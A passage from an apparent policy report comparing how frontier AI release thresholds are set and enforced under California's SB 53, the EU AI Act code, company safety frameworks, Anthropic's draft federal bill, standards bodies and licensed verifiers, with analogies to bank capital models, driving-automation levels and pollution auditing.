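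The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and also covers materially false statements about complying with the framework. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the duty formalised what it and other leading laboratories already did. That description is reasonable, and it explains why companies accepted the duty fairly easily.

An early dispute showed how hard such a duty is to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, because OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that this requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and conceded that its wording was ambiguous. An outside critic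 had noticed the ambiguity too, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists those safeguards as "probably" required. A court would have to work out what OpenAI had meant. The next company to draft a framework therefore has good reason to promise less and use vaguer wording.

The EU gives a regulator more information. Independent experts drafted its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier beyond what its current model can do. It promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. It also gives its unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, along with a report on each new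 model by the time of release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, so Meta must show its compliance another way.

The Commission can now also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the act itself, but a company that ignores its promises under the code loses its easiest defence. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million, and California would have to prove 900 violations to reach the same sum.

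The two laws differ most when a company rewrites its framework. California's SB 53 requires a developer to review the document every year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. Read literally, the act lets a company find that a model has reached its threshold, raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification weeks later. The public explanation would be embarrassing, and a prosecutor might try to argue that the company had broken the older version, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the new one.

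In the EU, a signatory to the code of practice must send the AI Office its updated framework within five business days. The office doesn't approve the change beforehand either. But the AI Act also obliges the developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a weakened threshold no longer meets that duty. The public sees less than in California, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where they are needed.

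### How the frameworks have held up

Companies have changed their frameworks often, and the changes point in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved persuasion out of the framework; reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the insider threats that its security had to withstand, eight days before releasing the first model that needed that security |
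| September 2025 | Google | Added a level for harmful manipulation; redefined its critical levels around the most severe threats |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Withdrew its unilateral promise to pause if safeguards fell behind; added Risk Reports, a roadmap and outside review |
| April 2026 | Google | Added "tracked" capability levels and a stricter security level |

Anthropic's February rewrite matters most for a staging law, because the company had been the first to publish a framework and its promise to pause had been the strictest in the industry. Anthropic (2026) explained the change partly by the limits of its tests, which could not establish whether models that had come close to some thresholds had crossed them. Laboratory studies with human participants took so long that a stronger model had usually appeared by the time they finished. The company also argued that one developer could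 not meet the most demanding safeguards alone while others went ahead without them, and an appendix to the policy now makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomed the new reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but noted that they are still largely self-reported. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

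A law that binds every developer can relieve this competitive pressure, but SB 53 does so only slightly, because a company can rewrite its own framework to match a rival's lower standards and still comply. A common minimum would have to come from the statute or a regulator.

Google's changes have been less dramatic. Google DeepMind (2025) described its sharper definitions as a way to reserve the most rigorous treatment for the gravest threats. That may be sensible, but it also means a model has to be more dangerous before that treatment applies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, judged the April 2026 version an improvement overall, but found the new governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgement. It also noted that this was the only version published without a press release.

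Companies have also missed commitments. Google promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit to be transparent about safety testing, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its promise. xAI committed to finish its framework by May 2025 but published it in August, after releasing Grok 4. No law then required either company to keep these commitments. SB 53 would now cover both failures, because it requires developers to publish a framework and a report by the time of deployment.

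The most serious test so far came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI disclosed this the day after reaching the conclusion, against its commercial interest, which is good evidence that frameworks do influence behaviour. But its April 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needed, only that further development would halt until OpenAI had written them. By September outsiders were running GPT-6 Astra at retail prices. Within weeks, then, the company had either ruled out the Critical level or settled on safeguards for it, and no US statute required anyone outside to agree.

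The French nonprofit SaferAI has graded the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) also scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any of the twelve stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified a capability at which they would stop development.

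The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours strict regulation, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators in six areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Anthropic got 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08, while xAI and Meta got about 1.1 to 1.2, a D. The two scorers disagree about some companies. In July 2025 SaferAI put Meta at 22 per cent, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind at 20, whereas the institute places Google DeepMind far ahead. Both sets of scores depend on the scorers' own criteria and predate the rewrites of 2026. The scorers do agree that companies leave out the parts a law would most need. A legal duty to comply with a framework has little force if the framework contains no number to comply with.

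### What banks did with their own risk models

Bank regulators have tried the same division of labour on a much larger scale. A bank has to fund part of every loan with its shareholders' money, which absorbs the loss if the borrower defaults. Under the simple rule, a loan of €100 to an ordinary company needs €8 of this capital. International rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight:

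capital = 8 per cent × risk weight × loan

Under the formula's standard assumptions for company loans, a bank that estimates a 1 per cent chance of default gets a risk weight of about 92 per cent and needs €7.39 of capital for a €100 loan. If it estimates 0.5 per cent, the risk weight falls to about 70 per cent and the capital to €5.57, about a quarter less.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records held by Germany's central bank to see what the banks did. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the simple rule. The economists could compare these two groups, as well as loans that different banks had made to the same company. Because the financial crisis affected both groups, this design accounts for the crisis pushing up defaults everywhere.

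In a 2014 version of the study, the default rates that banks estimated to calculate their capital were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Estimates for loans under the simple rule, where a low figure saved the bank nothing, showed no gap. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that their lending staff knew the risk was higher. Banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more. The large banks that could afford to build models cut their capital requirements and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks.

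This evidence about AI is indirect, but it is hard to dismiss for two reasons. Supervisors had examined and approved the banks' models, much as the AI Office sees a signatory's framework. And the economists could catch the banks only because thousands of borrowers defaulted, which gave them outcomes to compare with the estimates. If a developer understates the chance that its model will help somebody cause a catastrophe, there will be no outcome to compare with its estimate until the catastrophe happens. In the developers' favour, there are few of them, journalists and former staff watch them closely, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers.

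Bank regulators let banks keep using their own models, but in 2017 they agreed that a bank's model could not reduce its total requirement below 72.5 per cent of what the simple rule would give. A release law could work the same way. A company would apply its own thresholds, which could be stricter than the law's, but it could not publish the weights of an AI model that failed a public test, even if its own framework allowed it.

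### Developers know their models best

The case for letting developers set thresholds rests on their knowledge of their own models, and parts of it are strong. The people who trained a model know how to draw out its abilities, can test it months before anyone else sees it, and can revise a test in days. OpenAI's staff learned within days of the tests that Astra might be at the Critical level, and no regulator would have learned this as quickly. Anthropic published five versions of its policy, from 3.0 to 3.4, between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas the first annual review of SB 53's definitions will be in January 2027.

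Bankers made the same argument, and they did know their borrowers better than supervisors could, but the German evidence shows banks reporting something other than what they knew. Knowing a model well also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should accept. Developers' knowledge is limited too, as Anthropic explained its rewrite by saying that its scientists often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

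The argument is stronger for some of the five decisions in a stage boundary than for others. It supports letting developers run the tests, propose the triggers and design the safeguards, with oversight from outside auditors. It gives little support for letting them choose the threshold alone, and less for letting them change it in the week before a release.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has drafted a bill setting out its preferred version of this arrangement. Politico published the confidential draft, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text is 37 pages long, is dated 29 September and never names Anthropic. Its findings section is empty and several penalties are blank. Anthropic has since confirmed that the draft is its own. The draft puts the policy proposals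 from its June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) into statutory form.

The draft covers anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^25 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds a revenue test of $500 million. The largest developers would publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside evaluators to assess their models every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

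The department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July break-in at Hugging Face would almost certainly not have qualified.

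Advocates of strict AI rules objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identified three main faults. First, evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence or common standard, so developers would choose the cheapest and least demanding. Second, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer and its users. Third, the department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, even though the draft would displace state laws on the same subjects, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress. Hashim did rate the draft above the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

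David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, criticized the draft from the other side. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added that the figure was about one-hundredth of the compute behind leading models and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

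Sacks is right that the threshold's reach will grow. Based on estimates by Heim and Koessler and by Epoch AI, the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $3 million in 2026, which an ordinary start-up can raise. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that by the end of 2028, about twice as many models will exceed 10^25 operations as 10^26. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, and the revenue test would presumably spare small firms the heavier duties, as the same revenue figure does in California. The draft has no mechanism for raising the threshold, which is a better reason to worry about its reach than the starting value is.

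*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who made most of the company's case. Cimino called the draft a starting point for discussion and said it left out some of what the company wants. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion came straight from California law, and Cimino agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He said Commerce should be able to get a court order quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse. He also promised to rewrite the clause on state law so that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

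Anthropic's worry about abuse is easy to understand, since it had ninety minutes in June to take two models offline. Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare at the time, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called only days earlier for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A court hearing is one such protection, but Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to suspend a model first, with the company challenging the order in court straight afterwards. This sequence suits hosted models, because a wrongful suspension costs a few days of sales, while a wrongful delay could cause irreversible harm.

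It is unclear whether the draft would have prevented Anthropic's June recall. Stanciuc reports that it bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino wrote that it does not replace export controls or other national security powers. Congress would have to decide which reading it intended.

The draft leaves almost every decision about release stages to the developer. A company would write its own plan, choose its own evaluator and widen access on its own timetable. The government could intervene only once a catastrophe was imminent, which would be too late to recall any published weights.

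## Standards bodies and independent verifiers

Anthropic's draft bill would let each evaluator use its own methods, so two equally capable models could face tests of different difficulty. A standards body could write the same test for all developers, and an independent verifier could check each model against it. The two jobs require different skills and create different conflicts of interest.

### How a standard gains legal force

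A technical standard begins as a proposal to a committee. The members, mostly specialists whose employers pay for their time, draft a text, circulate it and revise it until they reach consensus. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. A determined industry can slow a text down, though a lone objector can't block it. The public may then comment, national standards bodies vote, and the organisation publishes the standard, usually for a fee. Compliance is voluntary at this point.

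A US agency can make a standard binding by naming it in a rule, a practice called incorporation by reference. A 1995 act requires federal agencies to use private consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own.

The EU has a milder method, the harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, submits a reference for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that officials must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough. Many committee documents never gain this status. For example, StandICT.eu's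 *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned guide to the AI Act standards that will give no presumption of conformity.

Suppose an act forbids developers from publishing the weights of a model that would materially help a novice make a biological weapon, and a harmonised standard specifies the test and a 20 per cent cutoff. A developer whose model scored 15 per cent could publish, and a regulator who suspected that the test had missed something would have to prove it. The presumption of conformity therefore moves the burden of proof from the developer to the regulator. A legislature that wanted the developer to bear that burden before an irreversible release would have to exclude open weights from the presumption.

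### What a committee can settle

Standards committees are good at describing a measurement so exactly that two laboratories get the same result, but they are less comfortable deciding how much risk is acceptable. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reported that the people writing the EU's AI standards were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and the authority. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belonged to the democratic process.

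IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines five measurable tiers of transparency for autonomous systems. It does not link the tiers to risk, so a company can tell which tier its product has reached but not which one it needs. A standard for release stages could easily have the same gap if it carefully defined "selected partner" but did not specify which models must start with release to selected partners.

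A standard can also link its levels to risk. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-critical electronics and software, has four safety integrity levels. The level depends on the danger from a failure, and a table lists the measures each level requires. The Commission has been even more specific about medical tests for infections such as HIV. Its specification sets the number of experiments, who must perform them, what they must record and the results a test must achieve. Experts can be this exact because they can check a blood test against samples whose infection status is known. Nobody has a collection of AI models known to have enabled an attack, so a committee could define a hacking test precisely and still have little evidence for its cutoff.

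### Two missed deadlines in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives the best evidence of what happens when a law relies on standards that nobody has written yet. The evidence is indirect, because these standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing credit, rather than frontier models. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write the standards, and they assigned the work to a joint committee called JTC 21.

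| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Deadline passes; CEN and CENELEC expect to finish in 2026 |
| June 2025 | Commission extends the deadline to August 2025, which also passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Council gives final approval to a law postponing the high-risk rules |
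| October 2026 | First standard appears, on quality management; the rest remain in development |

The standards expert Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the organisations' limited resources, and requirements in the act that no international standard had covered. The need for consensus also slowed the work, since JTC 21 is one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the governing boards asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed publication straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. To go faster, the bodies had to give up some of the wide participation that is their main claim to legitimacy.

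The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems partly because standards were missing, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The start date for most of these systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as machinery moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council approved the postponement on 29 June, about five weeks before the earlier of the two original dates. Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the change mostly bought Brussels time.

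The AI Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A spokesperson told Euronews (2025) in April 2025 that the Commission might consider temporary alternatives, but legislators instead postponed the rules that were waiting for standards. A release mandate that took effect only once a standard existed would risk the same delay, and companies on the standards committee would benefit from every month of disagreement. Including a provisional test in the act that creates the mandate would prevent this.

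In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for a group that promotes open-source software, lists slow adaptation to software among the current system's problems. The proposal covers common specifications and the designation of further standards organisations, so the Commission may in future have more than one source of technical specifications. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

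### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in January 2025 that about 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Companies can afford to send people to years of meetings, and they have much of the knowledge the committee needs. On a committee for release stages the imbalance would probably be worse, because only a few developers have run dangerous-capability tests on the strongest models, and each would be voting on a delay to its own products.

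Outsiders also find the work difficult to follow. According to the AI Standards Hub, anyone who wanted a clear picture of it before the first drafts opened for comment had to attend the meetings or piece one together from minutes and draft work programmes. Someone who had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21 complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for improvements.

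To limit industry influence over standards, the EU already helps pay for consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses to take part, national bodies vote on the text, and the Commission can decline to cite a standard that falls short of the law. These checks help little if only the companies have the data. A release law could require developers to give the committee their test results, require the committee to publish each member's employer, and leave the cutoff to a public authority. Industry members would then argue about how to run the biology test, where their knowledge is most useful, and would have less to gain by weakening it.

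### Frontier models have no agreed standard

No harmonised standard covers frontier models or the stages of their release. The Commission had not requested one by October 2026. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead, which, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly published general AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should assign responsibilities for AI, assess risks, keep records and review the results. Outside certifiers can confirm that a company does this. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on risk management. Neither standard contains a capability threshold, so a company could follow both and still publish the weights of any model.

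CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes voluntary technical guidance. In draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, first published in 2024 and revised in January 2025, NIST asks developers to decide in advance what level of risk they would not accept. In January 2026 it issued draft practices for running automated benchmark tests. These documents could help standardise measurement, but they leave the cutoff to the developer. CAISI's test results would help a committee choose a cutoff if the administration let the centre publish them again.

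The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, produced a series of reports in 2025 on risk thresholds, capability tests, safeguards and outside assessment. The reports describe and compare the companies' practices and are not binding. Under a bill from July 2026, developers could coordinate through the forum, CAISI or similar bodies to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models, after giving written notice (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk an antitrust suit. With protection from that risk, the forum's members could agree on a common first stage without waiting for a mandate, though any company could leave the agreement.

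### Driving levels and the systems just below the line

Carmakers and regulators already use a set of stages written by a private body. In 2014 SAE International, an association of engineers, published J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2 a person drives and must watch the road, even if the car steers and controls its own speed. At Level 3 the system drives under certain conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system also drives only under certain conditions, but nobody needs to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could.

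The US road safety agency had its own five-level scale from 2013 and dropped it for SAE's in 2016, which spared carmakers from classifying each system twice. California's 2018 rules on driverless permits made the levels a legal boundary, since the permits cover systems at Levels 3, 4 and 5 as defined in the September 2016 edition of J3016. SAE describes its levels as technical and not legal. It wrote them to help engineers talk to each other, so it had no reason to make them hard to evade.

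Uber tested the boundary before those rules existed. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they were not autonomous because an employee was always watching the road. The DMV disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona and obtained a California permit the following March.

Tesla avoided the permit requirement that Uber had failed to avoid. In correspondence made public in 2021, it told the DMV that the city-street version of its "Full Self-Driving" software was a Level 2 system because the driver had to supervise it at all times. Tesla's customers could therefore use it on ordinary roads without the company holding a driverless permit or reporting tests under the permit rules. The DMV told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering after seeing videos of dangerous driving. By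 contrast, Mercedes needed a deployment permit in 2023 for a Level 3 system that worked on certain motorways at up to 40 miles per hour. Tesla's system was used for far harder driving with less DMV oversight, because the level depends on the role that the manufacturer assigns to the human. The state turned to other laws, passing an act in 2022 against misleading names for partial automation, and the DMV won an advertising case against Tesla in late 2025.

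Developers could use the same argument under an AI release law. The July FRONTIER bill has the same exemption for development and evaluation as the state laws. A company could give 5,000 businesses access, call it an evaluation programme and collect feedback forms to support the claim. A law can make this harder by defining each stage with facts an outsider can check, such as the number of users and whether copies of the weights leave the developer's servers, and by letting the regulator reclassify a release.

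### Who would license, choose and pay the verifiers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) details how the government would license an independent verification organisation. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, metrics, staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep its methods up to date. An under secretary of commerce could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate. Expert panels could advise on licences.

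Under the July text, verifiers would help set the threshold as well as check whether companies meet it. They would judge whether a company's safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill specifies no common test, so one verifier might give heavy weight to faster drug discovery and approve a model that another, more worried about pathogens, would reject. Under the earlier June draft, CAISI would have decided what risk was acceptable, with help from the White House science office and security agencies, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting that draft.

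Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, while a test written into a statute would stay fixed. But developers would be the verifiers' customers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each very large developer must retain a verifier, which means choosing one and presumably paying it. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would have this duty. If five verifiers shared five clients, losing one client could put a verifier out of business.

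A free choice of verifier also lets a company benefit from chance. Take again the test of 50 simulated networks, which a model passes with fewer than 30 break-ins. A model whose true success rate is 66 per cent should fail, but it has about a 15 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its developer could commission five verifiers, each with its own 50 networks, and submit only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be:

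1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 56 per cent

The July bill includes some protection against lenient verifiers. The under secretary must revoke a licence if the models a verifier approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Obsolete methods are also grounds for revocation. Verifiers must disclose their funding, and Congress's auditors would report every year on their independence. But the threat of revocation is weakest for the worst harms, because a lenient verifier might approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster.

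*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly chose a group of factories whose auditors would be assigned at random and receive a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AI tests are harder to standardise than smoke measurements, but a second team can repeat them. It would be simple to have five developers pay into a pool and let the regulator choose each one's verifier.

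How verifiers are paid matters even more under the MONITOR Act, because the regulator's approval of each release would rest on their work. The summary by Hashim and colleagues leaves open who would choose and pay them. Under FRONTIER, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who decides whether to act. The July text also comes close to recognising new fine-tuning access and publication of weights as stage boundaries, since it lists both as examples of changes that can require a fresh risk assessment. The developer must publish a new report before or when it makes such a change, but does not have to wait for a verifier's consent.

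Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 proposal calls for outside audits of whole companies, would forbid shopping for favourable auditors, require breaks between industry and audit jobs in both directions, and urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on clients. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they describe. They grade audits by how much confidence they give:

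- the lowest of four levels matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it for frontier AI in general;
- the next level relies less on the company's own statements and looks at more of its internal information, and the leading developers should reach it soon;
- the two highest are not yet feasible, and only the top one could rule out serious deception by the company.

A release law could demand a higher level of assurance for each wider stage. The top level most clearly belongs before publication of weights, where deception would do the most harm, but a law that required it now would ban open frontier models until auditors learned how to provide it. The proposal recommends supervising the auditors through a nonprofit body modelled on the one Congress created for US financial auditors in 2002, after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from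 consulting for the company than from auditing it. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft's audits and data sharing could endanger trade secrets. The July text addresses this concern with a secure process for submitting reports. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) asks why anybody should build a new private industry to assess about five laboratories when government assessors might be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act uses government assessors. Their advantage is strongest if Congress pays for the staff. If it doesn't, private verifiers assigned by the government and funded by the developers are a reasonable substitute.

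### Legal limits on private rule-making

US courts allow private bodies to advise the government but are wary of letting them govern. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the whole industry. Congress then let producers propose minimum coal prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court accepted this in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority.

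In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone and internet fund. A private company, whose directors represent telephone companies, schools and other interested groups, estimates how much money the fund will need each quarter. The Federal Communications Commission publishes the estimates and uses them to calculate the charge, which takes effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The challengers said the company was in effect setting a tax. The Court disagreed, because the agency could change the estimates and made the final decision. A standards body could therefore propose a 20 per cent biology cutoff to a US regulator, which could adopt it after a short review if officials had real power to choose another figure.

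Lower courts have objected when a government official reviews a private body's decision too late. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. A verifier whose refusal blocked a release at once would be open to the same challenge. FRONTIER's referral to the Commerce Secretary is safer. MONITOR's approval by a regulator is also safer, as long as the regulator's staff do more than sign the verifier's report. The same court ruled in 2016 that Congress could not let Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write performance rules for the freight railways it competes with for track. A forum of large developers that set binding stages for start-ups would face a similar objection. These rulings matter for the self-regulatory organisation that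 the White House task force has considered, because no statute yet puts an official above it.

Federal rules also limit incorporation by reference to the edition of a standard that the agency names. If a rule adopted whatever edition was current, the standards committee could change the law by itself.

In the EU, a 1958 ruling called *Meroni* prevents institutions from giving private bodies broad discretion over policy. A later case, *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), deals with standards directly. It concerned crushed stone that had swelled and cracked the floors of a Dublin youth centre, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard and published its reference,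 and following it had legal effects. A developer could therefore ask EU judges what a harmonised release standard meant by "novice". The Commission has checked standards more closely since the ruling, and industry groups blame these checks for some of the delays.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused because the standards bodies sell them. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law outweighed the sellers' commercial interest. If a release standard contained the actual tasks in a biology or hacking test, the public could ask for those too. The Commission might refuse on grounds of public security, which the ruling did not concern, but developers can hardly follow a standard they are not allowed to read. The verifier should therefore keep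 the tasks, and the standard should leave them out.

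## How quickly each arrangement can revise a threshold

The EU's first AI standard appeared 41 months after the European Commission asked for it. Frontier models can outgrow a threshold in about a third of that time, so whoever sets a stage boundary will have to revise it, and several revisions may be needed before a slow procedure produces one. The evidence on speed is indirect, because it comes from coverage thresholds, export controls and other industries, but a release law would use the same procedures.

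### From draft to new number

In California an ordinary act takes about a year. SB 53 entered the legislature in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect the following January. Legislators can move faster when they face a deadline and mostly agree. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the EU's high-risk rules, and the Council gave final approval about seven months later. Bills in Congress can stall. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill on testing AI models, after its referral to committee on 29 September 2025.

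Some outdated definitions are never fixed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which added royalties to the price of digital recorders. Congress expected people to buy digital tape machines, and its definition of a recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When mp3 players arrived, a federal appeals court held that the act didn't cover them. The court conceded that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but Congress left the definition unchanged.

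US agencies are quicker in theory. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a range of several months to several years for going from a proposed rule to a final one, plus another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. Few significant rules are finished within eight months, even excluding drafting. A 2009 review of 16 rules by Congress's auditors found that they took about four years on average from start to finish, and the slowest took nearly 14. Congress can shorten the process by setting a deadline, limiting the comment period or waiving the White House review.

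Emergency procedures are much faster. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security skipped the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. The public could comment until 15 May, the day most of its requirements began to apply. But the short procedure saved time only because officials had already chosen their numbers, after spending the previous year consulting experts across the government.

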